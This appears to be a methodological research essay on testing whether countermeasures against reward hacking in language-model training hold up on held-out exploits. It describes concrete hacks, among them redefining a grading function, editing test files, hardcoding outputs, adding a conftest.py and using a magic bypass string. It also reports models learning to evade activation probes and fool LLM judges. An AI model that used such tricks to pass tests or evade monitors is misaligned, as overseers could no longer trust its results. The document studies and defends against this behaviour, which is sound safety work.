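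Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that reports of reward hacking state how they decide what counts as an exploit and not combine different mechanisms into one rate. Both would help here. If every exploit is labeled by mechanism, readers can see whether the serious or hard-to-detect exploits are just the ones that use different mechanisms from the rest.

Neither axis can cover exploits that nobody has found. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, proves that the training record looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks, so no monitor that relies on the record alone can tell the two cases apart. An experimenter assembling a group of hard-to-detect exploits needs information that the training monitor lacks, for example from a secure grader or a human reviewer. Bercovich and colleagues used automated classification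 and manual spot checks, so hacks that got past both are missing from their 3,632, and their detection rates are probably somewhat too high.

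## Surface-form splits and features shared between training and test environments

A surface-form split tests the same exploit in the same kind of task, changing only details such as the problem, names, wording or random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). The harness, the part of an environment that carries over from task to task, also stays the same. It consists of the prompt template, the folder layout, the tools and the grading code. In the coding task, an experimenter might penalise edits to `test.py` on the meeting-room problem, then test the agent on a problem about railway platforms in a folder with the same four files.

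A good result on a surface-form split is evidence only that the countermeasure works on new cases of the exploit it was built on. But countermeasures can do poorly even on these cases, and a split by mechanism or domain can turn out to be only a surface-form split without the experimenter noticing.

### A new random seed

Wong and colleagues found a difference between training runs that differed only in their seeds. In their coding environment, Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode problems and is told in the prompt that `run_tests()` will evaluate its answers. If the model defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one, so an answer can pass without solving the problem. On the standard problem set, the model learned this hack in all ten runs that had no countermeasure.

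One of Wong and colleagues' countermeasures was a penalty triggered by a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) instead of the text it writes. The probe scored each answer from 0 (honest) to 1 (a hack). They trained it on answers from the original model and from the first three hacking runs. On answers held out of training, it separated hacks from the rest with an AUC of 0.983.

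They then trained the model again with the penalty in place, using the three seeds that had supplied the probe's training data and seven new ones. The seed mainly sets the order in which the model meets the problems. The problems, prompt, exploit and grader were the same in all ten runs. (The appendix says that the problems behind the probe's training data overlap with a medium-difficulty training set, and also that these runs used that set. Any overlap would have affected all ten seeds, so it can't explain a difference between them.)

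To find out whether the model was learning to evade the probe, Wong and colleagues measured representation drift. For an answer y,

drift(y) = p(a_trained(y)) − p(a_original(y)),

where a_trained(y) and a_original(y) are the activations that the trained and the original model produce for y, and p is the probe's score. The text is the same in both terms, so any difference comes from how the model represents it. If a hack scores 0.90 on the original model's activations and 0.58 on the trained model's, the drift is −0.32. The hack itself hasn't changed, but it looks more honest to the probe.

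Average drift was 0.0 on the reused seeds (95 percent interval −0.01 to 0.01) and −0.32 on the new ones (−0.36 to −0.27). The probe suppressed hacking in both groups, and hacking never broke out on the reused seeds. A developer who tested only on the reused seeds would have concluded that the model doesn't learn to evade this probe. A developer who tested on new seeds but looked only at the hacking rate would also have missed the drift.

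It is hard to say how worrying a drift of −0.32 is. Another probe, trained on unrelated examples of deception, had a similar drift of −0.24, and most of the runs penalised with it ended in hacking. That probe was less accurate (AUC 0.84 on the coding answers), and the model first learned to write hacks that the probe already misjudged, shifting its activations only later. The more accurate probe probably kept suppressing hacking because it misjudged few hacks. Suppression carried over to new seeds, but the drift suggests that it might not survive longer or stronger training. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must fit a particular run very closely to prevent evasion completely, and that building probes for exact reruns is probably impractical in real training. The evidence comes from one small model, with three seeds in one group and seven in the other.

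### New names

In the same environment, the grading function is always named `run_tests` in the training prompt. During evaluation, Wong and colleagues replace that name with one of eleven others, such as `verify_answer` or `check_solution`, to make sure that the model hasn't just learned to define `run_tests` every time.

A penalty might teach the model never to define `run_tests` without stopping it from defining `verify_answer`, and a test with the old name would miss that. But renaming the function can also make a countermeasure look better than it is. If a model defines `run_tests` out of habit when the grader has another name, the definition has no effect, so the real tests run and the measured hacking rate is low with or without a penalty. The penalised model's rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate of an unpenalised model on the same renamed tasks.

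### How a harder split becomes a surface-form split

Leakage occurs when the training and test sets share a feature that lets a model or detector do well on the test without the generalization the experimenter claims. Suppose a developer has two versions of the four-file folder, one in which only test edits work and one in which only hardcoding works. The developer penalises test edits in the first version and finds that hardcoding also becomes rarer in the second.

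The model may have become less willing to cheat, or it may only have learned to write honest programs when it sees a folder containing `problem.md` and `test_cases.json`. Either lesson would reduce hardcoding in such a folder, but only the first would help elsewhere. The table shows how each lesson would change the hacking rate compared with a model trained without the penalty.

| What the penalty taught the model | Same harness, trained exploit | Same harness, held-out exploit | New harness, trained exploit | New harness, held-out exploit |
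|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid this one exploit | lower | unchanged | lower | unchanged |
| Behave in this harness | lower | lower | unchanged | unchanged |
| Don't cheat | lower | lower | lower | lower |

A split by mechanism inside one harness gives results for only the first two columns. The second and third rows are identical there, so the results can't show which of those two rows is true. If the second row is true, the model has treated the new exploit as another case in a familiar setting, and the split by mechanism has worked like a surface-form split.

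Models can tie their behaviour closely to a setting. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the loophole notice from their puzzle, the hacking rate fell from nearly 100 percent to almost zero. In Ward and colleagues' follow-up, hacking learned on the puzzle did not spread to four of five versions of the programming prompt that looked less like the puzzle. These results concern hacking, but suppression of hacking could be tied to a setting in the same way.

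Leakage can enter by several routes, and a single dataset may have more than one.

### A hint in every problem

The djinn problems have a different flaw in each grader but share almost everything else. EleutherAI acknowledges that its training and test exploits, though disjoint, were "highly aligned in style, format and genre", because all the problems were programming questions with some possible exploit. Every problem also includes a hint about its exploit, such as a false note about the evaluation method.

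A model could therefore learn one rule for all the types: when a programming problem comes with an odd note about its evaluation, do whatever the note makes possible. The transfer of hacking that EleutherAI measured could come from this rule or from a broader ability to look for flaws.

A countermeasure trained on djinn would have the same problem in reverse. A penalty on the training types could teach the model to ignore odd notes. Hacking would then fall on every held-out type, because the notes are the main way to find the exploit in each one. This would look like broad suppression, but the training would not stop an agent that finds a flaw by reading the grader's files instead of a note.

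EleutherAI discusses the shared format mainly as a problem with its two control models, whose training data did not resemble the test problems in style, format or content. The gap between these models and the exploit-trained one was therefore probably larger than it would be in a real training run. A closer control would be a model fine-tuned on honest solutions to the djinn problems, with the hints left in. If that model also began to exploit the test problems more often, some of the exploit-trained model's increase would be due to familiarity with the format.

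### An instruction to cheat left in the transcript

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on the *Terminal Wrench* transcripts and measured how much the prompt that told the agents to hack reveals. They gave a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, only the first two actions of each transcript. It reached an AUC of about 0.97, the same as GPT-5.4 reached on full transcripts with the prompt still visible.

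A detector trained on these transcripts could appear to work very well on any held-out exploit, because the same instruction precedes every hack. Belenky and colleagues therefore left the unedited hacks out of both training and testing. They used the edited version of the data, in which the prompt has been removed and a language model has rewritten the agents' messages to remove explicit references to hacking.

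Some rewritten transcripts still mentioned an assignment to cheat, for example when the agent called itself an authorised "Red Team" agent. Belenky and colleagues used a list of phrases and a second language model to flag such statements in 1,246 of the 3,632 edited hacks (34.3 percent), and dropped those transcripts. The true share could be lower, because they set the filter to remove too many rather than too few and did not check its calibration by hand.

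On the cleaned data, their detector had an AUC of 0.947 and caught 83 percent of hacks at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. When they removed the agents' written reasoning at test time, the AUC fell to 0.62. A second detector, trained without the reasoning, reached 0.76. Most of the signal was therefore in what the agents wrote. Because all the hacking agents had been told to cheat, some of that signal may still reflect the instruction, and that part would be missing from hacks that a model discovers during training.

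There is some evidence that the detector doesn't depend entirely on telltale phrases. Belenky and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reasoning in 30 correctly detected hacks in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged, and the detector still caught 23. The seven it missed suggest that it depends on those phrases in part.

### Identical prompts and familiar sources

Quan and colleagues had to deal with a simpler kind of leakage in *RH-Detect*, whose 92,761 rows include short dialogues, long agent transcripts and multiple-choice questions. A random split can put the same prompt in both training and testing, for instance with the hacking answer in training and the clean answer in testing. A detector might then recognise the prompt and classify the second answer by how much it differs from the first.

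To prevent this, Quan and colleagues hashed each prompt and kept all rows with the same hash on the same side of the split. Identical prompts then never appear on both sides, but the two sides still share other features of the dataset, such as recurring task templates, formatting habits and the labelling method. A random split within a source can therefore overstate how well a detector will do on data from other sources.

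Their results give a rough idea of how large the overstatement can be. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer YES or NO to whether a transcript contained a hack. For the open-ended data they had six sources at the time: School of Reward Hacks, Countdown-Code, one collection each by Jozdien and Matonski, and two sets of transcripts of agents using tools over many turns, MALT (from the evaluation group METR) and TRACE (from the company Patronus). When the training and test sets both included all six sources but shared no prompts, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.783 to 0.997. They then held out each source in turn, removing it from training and testing the detector only on that source.

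| Held-out source | Test transcripts | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Average of the six | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

The average gain was 0.036 on unfamiliar sources, compared with 0.214 on familiar ones. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the familiar-source test pools 514 transcripts from all six sources and includes long ones cut to fit, while the rotations leave out very long transcripts and weight each source equally. Even so, most of the difference probably comes from what the detector had learned about the sources. Fine-tuning also made the detector's mistakes on unfamiliar sources more confident, raising its average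 log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily, from 0.550 to 1.373.

The format of the examples mattered even more. A detector fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions reached an AUC of 0.999 on new multiple-choice questions but only 0.492 on open-ended transcripts, which is no better than guessing. A detector fine-tuned on open-ended transcripts scored 0.445 on the multiple-choice questions, down from 0.587 before fine-tuning.

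The rotations are a stricter test of whether detection transfers than a random split, which changes too little between training and testing. But holding out a source changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused a drop. Hash grouping also doesn't catch paraphrases of the same task in two sources, so a large gain like the one on Jozdien could partly reflect a resemblance to the other data.

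The comparison mentioned earlier found a gap of 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points between judges' accuracy on the two tool-use sources (MALT and TRACE) and on the other four. It also changes too many things at once, so Quan and colleagues call it descriptive. The gap comes from a separate test of off-the-shelf models without fine-tuning, so leakage from the benchmark's training data can't have caused it. On the tool-use sources, the four strongest judges mainly missed more hacks, and the share they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. GPT-5 Nano, a weaker judge that flagged many honest answers on the other sources, was 9.4 points more accurate on the tool-use sources.

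Quan and colleagues could rule out class balance and the choice of threshold as full explanations, because measures that don't depend on either also fell. Isolating the effect of tool use would require comparing the same tasks and exploits with and without tool calls.

### One trick that opens every task

When many tasks share the same grading code, a model can use one flaw in that code to exploit all of them. A test on new tasks then measures whether the model repeats the same exploit. Wong and colleagues designed their coding environment this way, so a few lines that redefine the grading function are enough to pass any problem. In one of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, GPT-OSS found an exploit of this kind on its own when it installed a dummy shell program.

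Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use a toy model in *Wrong the Same Way* to explain why training favours such tricks. They trained a very small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with all 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. The grader accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong string per problem. They varied how many problems accepted the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the total number of accepted wrong answers fixed.

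The hack fraction is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over the problems. It was about 0.128 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it fell to 0.025 when each problem had its own wrong string and rose to 0.160 when all 64 problems shared one.

This happens because all the problems use the same weights. If a wrong string earns reward on one problem, training makes the model more likely to produce it on the others too. Problems that accept the string raise its probability, and problems that reject it lower that probability. If only one problem in 64 accepts the string, the other 63 all lower its probability. In a version where each problem had its own parameters, the hack fraction did not depend on how many problems shared the string.

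The upward trend with sharing held at every learning rate at which training converged, but it was much less certain whether the shared trick ended up above its starting level. The ten runs behind the average of 0.160 ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, which is below the starting level. At a learning rate three times higher, the hack fraction for the shared string rose by 0.60 on average. Li and colleagues used a tiny model and one-step arithmetic, so it is only a plausible guess that agents with files and tools behave the same way.

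If the guess is right, a shared runtime distorts both hacking and suppression results. Hacking appears to spread widely because training has strongly reinforced one trick that works on every task. Penalizing that trick then appears to protect every held-out task, because no other exploit has had a chance to develop. An experimenter can check for this by submitting each trained exploit, unchanged, to the graders of the held-out environments. If the split by mechanism is clean, every submission should fail.

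### The same model on both sides

Language models now write much of the material in these experiments, and the same model often writes both the training and test material. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most of the hints in djinn, for both groups of exploit types. If its bogus notes tend to use certain phrases, a model under training could learn to recognise those phrases. Having a different model or a person write the held-out hints would remove this possibility with little effort. The source-held-out rotations in *RH-Detect* also remove it, as a side effect, because GPT-4o wrote the answers in School of Reward Hacks, Claude Sonnet 4 those in Jozdien's collection and o4-mini those in Countdown-Code.

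The judge can also cause leakage. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a penalty from a larger model, Qwen3 235B, which checked each answer for hacks. The trained model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. The share of hacks followed by an explanatory block rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5 to 21 percent. On the first three seeds, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent.

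Scoring the held-out exploits with a different judge may not avoid this. Three other language models that took no part in the training also lost 30 to 34 percent of their accuracy on the same runs. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have resisted. Until somebody shows that, a low hacking rate according to any language-model judge could mean that the model has learned what such judges overlook. Wong and colleagues could detect the judges' errors because their environment also runs the real tests on each answer.

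### Checking a split for leakage

The first check is to group related examples before training and put each group entirely in the training set or the test set. Quan and colleagues grouped by prompt hash. Belenky and colleagues grouped by task, because *Terminal Wrench* contains several transcripts of each task, some hacking and some honest. Grouping by task also catches rewrites that hashing misses. If the railway-platform problem is a rewritten meeting-room problem, the two belong together but have different hashes. An experimenter can also group by prompt template, by the model that wrote the material, or by source. Each step makes the test stricter but leaves fewer independent groups. With six sources, holding out each in turn gives only six results to average.

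Next, the experimenter trains a simple classifier on the prompt alone. For a detector, the classifier predicts whether the transcript contains a hack. An AUC well above 0.5, like the 0.97 from the first two actions in *Terminal Wrench*, means that the labels leak. For a countermeasure, the classifier learns to tell exploitable training environments from ordinary tasks, and the experimenter then tests it on the held-out environments. If it recognises those too, the model could recognise them by the same features.

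This check shows only what a model could use, so a high score doesn't prove that the model relies on the prompt. A simple classifier may also score low because it misses a subtler cue. For detectors, comparing runs within each task can partly settle whether they rely on the prompt, because hacking and honest runs of the same task share a description. Belenky and colleagues made this comparison for the detector they had trained without the agents' reasoning and got an AUC of 0.72, the same as across all tasks. They concluded that the detector relied on patterns of action and had not memorised task descriptions.

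After training, the experimenter changes the harness while keeping the exploit available. In the coding task, this could mean renaming `test_cases.json`, moving the tests to another folder, rewording the prompt and changing how the agent submits its program. The experimenter should test both the penalised and the unpenalised model on the trained and held-out exploits in both harnesses, which fills all four result columns of the earlier table. If the unpenalised model stops hacking in the new harness, the test can't measure the penalty's effect there. If only the penalised model's hacking rate goes back up, restoring the old features one at a time will show which of them the good behaviour depended on.

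Detectors allow a version of the swap that takes less work. Belenky and colleagues removed or shuffled the tags that mark commands and observations in the transcripts, then tested their detector again. The AUC fell by at most 0.005, so the detector was not relying on those tags.

The last check uses honest tasks that carry the same cues as the exploitable ones. *Terminal Wrench* includes runs in which an agent was told to cheat but either solved the task properly or failed it. As a judge, GPT-5.4 gave these runs a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for successful runs without the instruction. Belenky and colleagues say that the judge was right to react to the adversarial context in the agents' reasoning, and like Bercovich and colleagues, they left these runs out when they measured its accuracy. That is a fair way to reproduce the published figure, but it leaves unclear whether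 the judge detects cheating or only the instruction to cheat. Belenky and colleagues trained their own detector with such runs as honest examples, and its AUC fell only from 0.965 to 0.947 when the test included them.

The honest tasks used to test a countermeasure should make the suspicious-looking action the correct one. A user might point out that an expected output in `test_cases.json` is wrong and ask the agent to fix it, or a problem might include a true note about the evaluation, such as the output format the grader needs. If the penalised model refuses to edit the file or ignores the note, it has probably learned to avoid those cues. Its low hacking rate on the held-out exploits would then be weak evidence of how it behaves on exploits without those cues.

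## Judging whether a held-out exploit is new to the model

A held-out exploit is excluded from the countermeasure's training, but it may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, which contains a lot of code and writing about code, including accounts of how programs cheat tests. It may also be only a slight variation on an exploit used in the countermeasure's training. In either case, a good result is weaker evidence that the countermeasure works on unfamiliar exploits than the term "held-out" suggests.

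An exploit can be new in three ways. It is untrained if the countermeasure's training data doesn't contain it. It is unknown if the model didn't learn it in pretraining or other earlier training. It is distant if no small change to a trained exploit would produce it.

Suppose a developer penalises the meeting-room agent only for rewriting `test.py`. The table lists four exploits the developer might use as the held-out test.

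| Held-out exploit | Untrained? | Unknown? | Distant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answers in `test_cases.json` | yes | no | no, it is the same kind of edit to another file |
| Hardcode the listed outputs | yes | no | yes |
| Add a comment containing a password that the developer invented and built into the grader | yes | yes, at least the password | yes |
| Exit before the checks run, when some training attempts already did so | no | no | no |

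Hardcoding is held out of training and unlike the exploit being penalized, but some models already have it before the countermeasure's training starts. OpenAI's Codex agent, for example, hardcoded answers on a few clearly stated problems without any instruction to cheat. If the penalty on `test.py` also reduces hardcoding, it has affected a different exploit, which is useful to the developer. But this is much weaker evidence about exploits that a model first discovers during training.

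### Searching the training data

To check that a model hasn't been trained on an exploit, the experimenter searches the training data for it and for near matches. Filtering by outcome can't replace this search, because a successful hack passes the tests. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 example solutions to their arithmetic puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. About 1.2 percent of those, fewer than 200, were hacks.

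Hacks this rare are easy to miss. A reviewer who read 50 of the kept examples at random would have seen no hack more than half the time. Yet the hacks had a large effect on some models. Of eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. After fine-tuning on the filtered examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, ended with hack rates above 96 percent. Rates stayed low for some other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly hacked at all.

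The amount of contamination also matters. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. In all three models, hacking began latest with 5 percent. An experimenter who finds the held-out exploit in the training data should therefore report how much of it the data contained.

A search can also fail because it looks for the wrong thing. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026), researchers at Meta and Duke University trained four models on hard programming problems with a grader that ran pytest, a standard Python testing tool. They counted an answer as a hack if it contained one of three known mechanisms, passed pytest and failed a stricter grader. The mechanisms were exiting early, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and adding a `conftest.py`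 file that changes how pytest reports failures.

The two Qwen models also learned to hardcode test cases. None of the three detectors checks for hardcoding, and hardcoded answers also pass the stricter grader because it runs the same test inputs. An experimenter who planned to hold out hardcoding and relied on these labels would have wrongly concluded that the training runs contained none.

### Measuring what the model can already do

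Experimenters rarely have the model's pretraining data, so they have to use the model's behaviour to judge whether an exploit is new to it. The usual measure is the base rate, or how often the model uses the exploit before the training under study. This rate is worth measuring both with and without a request to hack.

In EleutherAI's first djinn study, fine-tuning mostly strengthened exploits that the models could already find when asked. Hacking spread to untrained exploits largely because the models already knew them.

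Mock replacement, in which the program uses Python's `unittest.mock` to swap out the grader's comparison functions, was an exception. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find it only after fine-tuning on other exploit types. This is the study's best evidence that training on some exploits can help a model find one it couldn't find before. But `unittest.mock` is an ordinary part of Python, and both models had very probably read about it. Before fine-tuning, they may have lacked the idea of using it against a grader, or just practice with the problem format.

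A third condition could spell out the exploit step by step in the prompt to test whether the model can carry it out. This would make base rates easier to interpret. The table shows how one might read the results for a model without any countermeasure.

| Not asked to hack | Asked to hack | Given the steps | Likely meaning | Value as a test of a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| often | often | often | known, and the model is inclined to use it | good |
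| rarely | often | often | known, but the model is not inclined to use it | poor unless something first makes the model inclined to hack |
| rarely | rarely | often | unknown, or hard to find | good only if the model finds it during training without the countermeasure |
| rarely | rarely | rarely | too hard | none |

It takes many attempts to show that a model rarely uses an exploit. If the model never uses it in n independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). Zero hacks in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent. At that rate, a training run with 50,000 attempts would contain about 150 hacks for reinforcement learning to reward.

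In its second study, EleutherAI tried to estimate very low exploit rates with less compute by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit. At the first checkpoint this gave an estimate of about 0.0000003 percent, while direct sampling gave 0.03 percent. The method missed most early exploits because the model hadn't reasoned its way to them. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits had no exploit-related words in the reasoning, compared with 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI describes the early ones as looking accidental. A small base rate may therefore come from poor code that happens to pass a weak grader, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned the exploit.

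One could instead ask the model directly. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues put six two-option questions to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, such as whether calling `os._exit(0)` at the start of a solution is a reward hack or a legitimate safeguard. The model identified the hacks both before and after reinforcement learning. But because each question describes the exploit, a right answer shows only that the model can recognise the exploit, not that it would think of it. The model was also less reliable when asked about a solution it was considering itself. It sometimes described the exploit as a way to prevent reward hacking, and did so more after training.

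### New or merely difficult

A model may avoid an exploit because the countermeasure worked, because it doesn't know the exploit, or because the exploit is too hard for it. All of these produce the same low rate. In the second djinn study, for example, the four late types never appeared before checkpoint 25. A developer who had added a penalty and tested at checkpoint 15 would have measured zero on all four and might have credited the penalty. The model without a penalty also scored zero at that point. (The doubt about which problems this model trained on doesn't affect the argument.)

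Finding an exploit can also take several tries in the same setting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes a test in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games and the solution in a hidden file. The three models that hacked often needed several games before they first used the solution, and then almost always did so again. A test with one game per model would have recorded much less hacking, and the difference would not have been due to any countermeasure.

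The experimenter should compare the penalised model with an unpenalised one at the same stage of training, and also test whether each can carry out the exploit when given the steps. If both can, but only the unpenalised model uses the exploit without being given them, the penalty has probably suppressed it. If neither uses it, the experimenter should train for longer or choose another exploit.

The amount of training a model needs before it starts hacking varies a good deal. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. The same starting model reached onset at quite different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and repeated runs with identical settings also differed.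 A simulator they fitted to ten runs of a 0.6B model predicted the median onset for a 4B model under eight unseen settings with an average error of 11.3 percent. An experimenter could use a similar simulator to choose a run long enough for the unpenalised model to start hacking.

### Predicting which exploit training will find

A base rate on its own is a poor guide to what a model will learn, because reinforcement learning strengthens an exploit only when the grader rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two requirements into one number, measured before training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge of each answer. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues calculated the exposure:

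exposure = 256 × p × FPR.

Here 256 is the number of answers per training step, and p is the share of the starting model's answers that consist of the pattern, estimated from 4,000 answers. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepted the pattern as correct. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded uses per step. Suppose one pattern makes up 2 percent of answers and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, while another makes up 1 percent and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time. Their exposures are about 3.1 and 2.3, so training should favor the first, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

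The patterns were so rare in the original model (19 of 174,760 answers) that it would never have found them in the training time available, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in a short fine-tuning stage. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated the amounts between runs so that a pattern's frequency varied independently of how easily it fooled the judge. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of successful wrong answers had risen by at least 5 points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. They also ran six tests with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions, and four tests in which a rule blocked one pattern.

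| Predictor | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two planted patterns (6) | One pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Model's frequency alone | 2 | 4 | not reported |

Each figure is the number of runs in which the predictor identified the first pattern to be exploited. In the blocked runs, which are the closest to a countermeasure, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the model had exploited before, and the model moved to another after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps. Exposure could therefore help a developer choose which exploits to hold out, since those with the highest exposure after the penalised ones are the most likely replacements.

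Exposure predicts which exploit a model learns first much better than which ones it learns later. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the initially more frequent pattern took over first, the other pattern overtook it by step 300. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, and this difference became decisive once the first pattern filled most of the model's answers. An exploit that looks negligible before training can be the main one at the end.

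Prompt difficulty mattered as well. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted hack was often the only rewarded answer in its group of eight. The training method scales rewards within each group, and an accepted answer receives an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. With q at about 0.2 the advantage is around 1.9, and with q at about 0.65 it is around 0.7. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

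Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach widespread hacking, but they compared whole runs with different starting models and settings. Lyu and colleagues mostly ranked patterns competing within one run, where the settings are the same. Base rates are therefore probably more useful for ranking exploits within a run than for forecasting when hacking will take over.

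The main limitation for judging novelty is that Lyu and colleagues already knew about every pattern and had deliberately taught it to the model. Exposure can't be calculated for an exploit nobody has thought of. The study also covered only one 1.5B model.

### Published descriptions as prior knowledge

A model can learn about an exploit without seeing it performed. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on invented documents. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour.

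In the largest model, the first set of documents raised reward hacking on office-style tasks from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. On coding problems with a test function that the model could overwrite, a smaller model tried to overwrite it in 0.09 percent of cases after the first set, compared with 0.02 percent without any documents. More realistic training afterwards reduced overwriting to about zero.

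A base-rate test at that stage would have missed the documents' effect, which appeared in a further experiment. Hu, Wright and colleagues took models whose reward-seeking had become very rare after ordinary training and trained them in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, and the models that had read the pro-hacking documents showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others. Earlier reading can therefore affect what a model learns later even when its current behaviour gives no sign of it, so a low base rate does not reliably show that an exploit is unknown to the model.

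*Shallow Beliefs* reports a similar effect on speed. After training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, Llama 3.3 70B learned to hack faster and more reliably than the original model, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The documents also included facts about the hacks. Because the training prompt already hinted at the hacks, the documents' approval of hacking may have mattered more than these facts, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

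Learning about exploits from documents doesn't make a model equally likely to use each one. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained four models on documents covering the testing environment, then used reinforcement learning with a prompt that didn't mention hacking. All four learned to hack, but Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly exited early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used `conftest.py`. A split that trains on early exits and holds out `conftest.py` would therefore hold out a minor exploit for Gemma and Llama but the main one for Qwen.

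A model can also learn about a held-out exploit by accident, because researchers publish their exploits. The djinn appendix describes each exploit type and prints the magic string `BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK`. That exploit may not be new to a model whose pretraining data includes the page, though it would be new to a model trained before the page was published. Experimenters can reduce the problem by inventing new strings and file names after the model's training cutoff, or by keeping some exploits private. New strings make only the details unfamiliar, though, because the idea of a password that switches off the tests is much older than djinn.

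### Retraining without the nearest exploit

How distant a held-out exploit is depends on how much the trained exploits help the model use or avoid it. An experimenter can test this by repeating the countermeasure's training without the trained type that seems closest to the held-out one, and checking whether the result on the held-out type changes. The repeat should leave out that trained type's problems completely, because if they stay in training without the penalty, the model can practise the exploit and earn reward for it.

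Removing any exploit type also shrinks the training set, so the experiment needs a control that removes an unrelated type of similar size. Suppose a model uses the held-out exploit in 40 percent of attempts without a countermeasure and in 10 percent after training on every type. The rate is 28 percent when training omits the nearest type and 13 percent when it omits the unrelated type. The nearest type then accounts for about 15 of the 30 points of suppression, and the held-out exploit was much closer to the training exploits than its separate name implied. Each condition needs several seeds because hacking rates vary between runs.

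The djinn types include two obvious pairs to try:

- One pair is the two magic-string types. The trained one has only 15 problems, so removing it might change little even though the exploits are nearly identical.
- In the other pair, the trained type puts the test cases in the question, and the program stores their answers. The held-out type has a small fixed test suite, and the program again stores the answers. The graders have different flaws, but the hacking programs look much the same. The trained type has 83 problems, so a change would be easier to detect.

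This design is a proposal. In the nearest published experiment, Quan and colleagues trained a detector without School of Reward Hacks and then tested it on that source, but they kept similar sources in the training data. Also removing the source that most resembles School of Reward Hacks would show how much of the detector's performance depended on the resemblance.

### Choices that the tests leave open

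The experimenter still has to decide how similar two exploits must be to count as a near match. The answer depends partly on the model, because a strong model may generalize directly from editing tests to editing a `conftest.py` file when a weak one can't. Retraining measures how much the nearest type contributed, but the experimenter chooses which type to call nearest and might choose wrongly. Trying two or three candidates is safer but takes more training runs.

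The hardest of these judgements is whether an exploit is new to the model. Without access to the pretraining data, an experimenter can show that a model has already learned an exploit but can't prove that it hasn't. A base rate of zero shows only that the model didn't use the exploit in a given number of attempts, under a particular prompt that may or may not have asked it to hack. It would be reasonable to publish the base rate, the number of attempts and the prompt beside the result, and let readers decide whether the exploit counts as new.

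Experimenters will also often face a trade-off. An exploit the model already knows gives a clear result, because the unpenalised model uses it and the countermeasure has something to suppress. An unknown exploit would be closer to what developers worry about, but the unpenalised model may never find it, and then the test can't show whether the countermeasure works.

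## How the choice of axis limits the claim a result supports

Saying that a countermeasure "generalizes to held-out exploits" is a claim about what the model learned. A test measures only how often the model hacked in a particular set of episodes, so the claim also needs an argument that connects it to the measurement.

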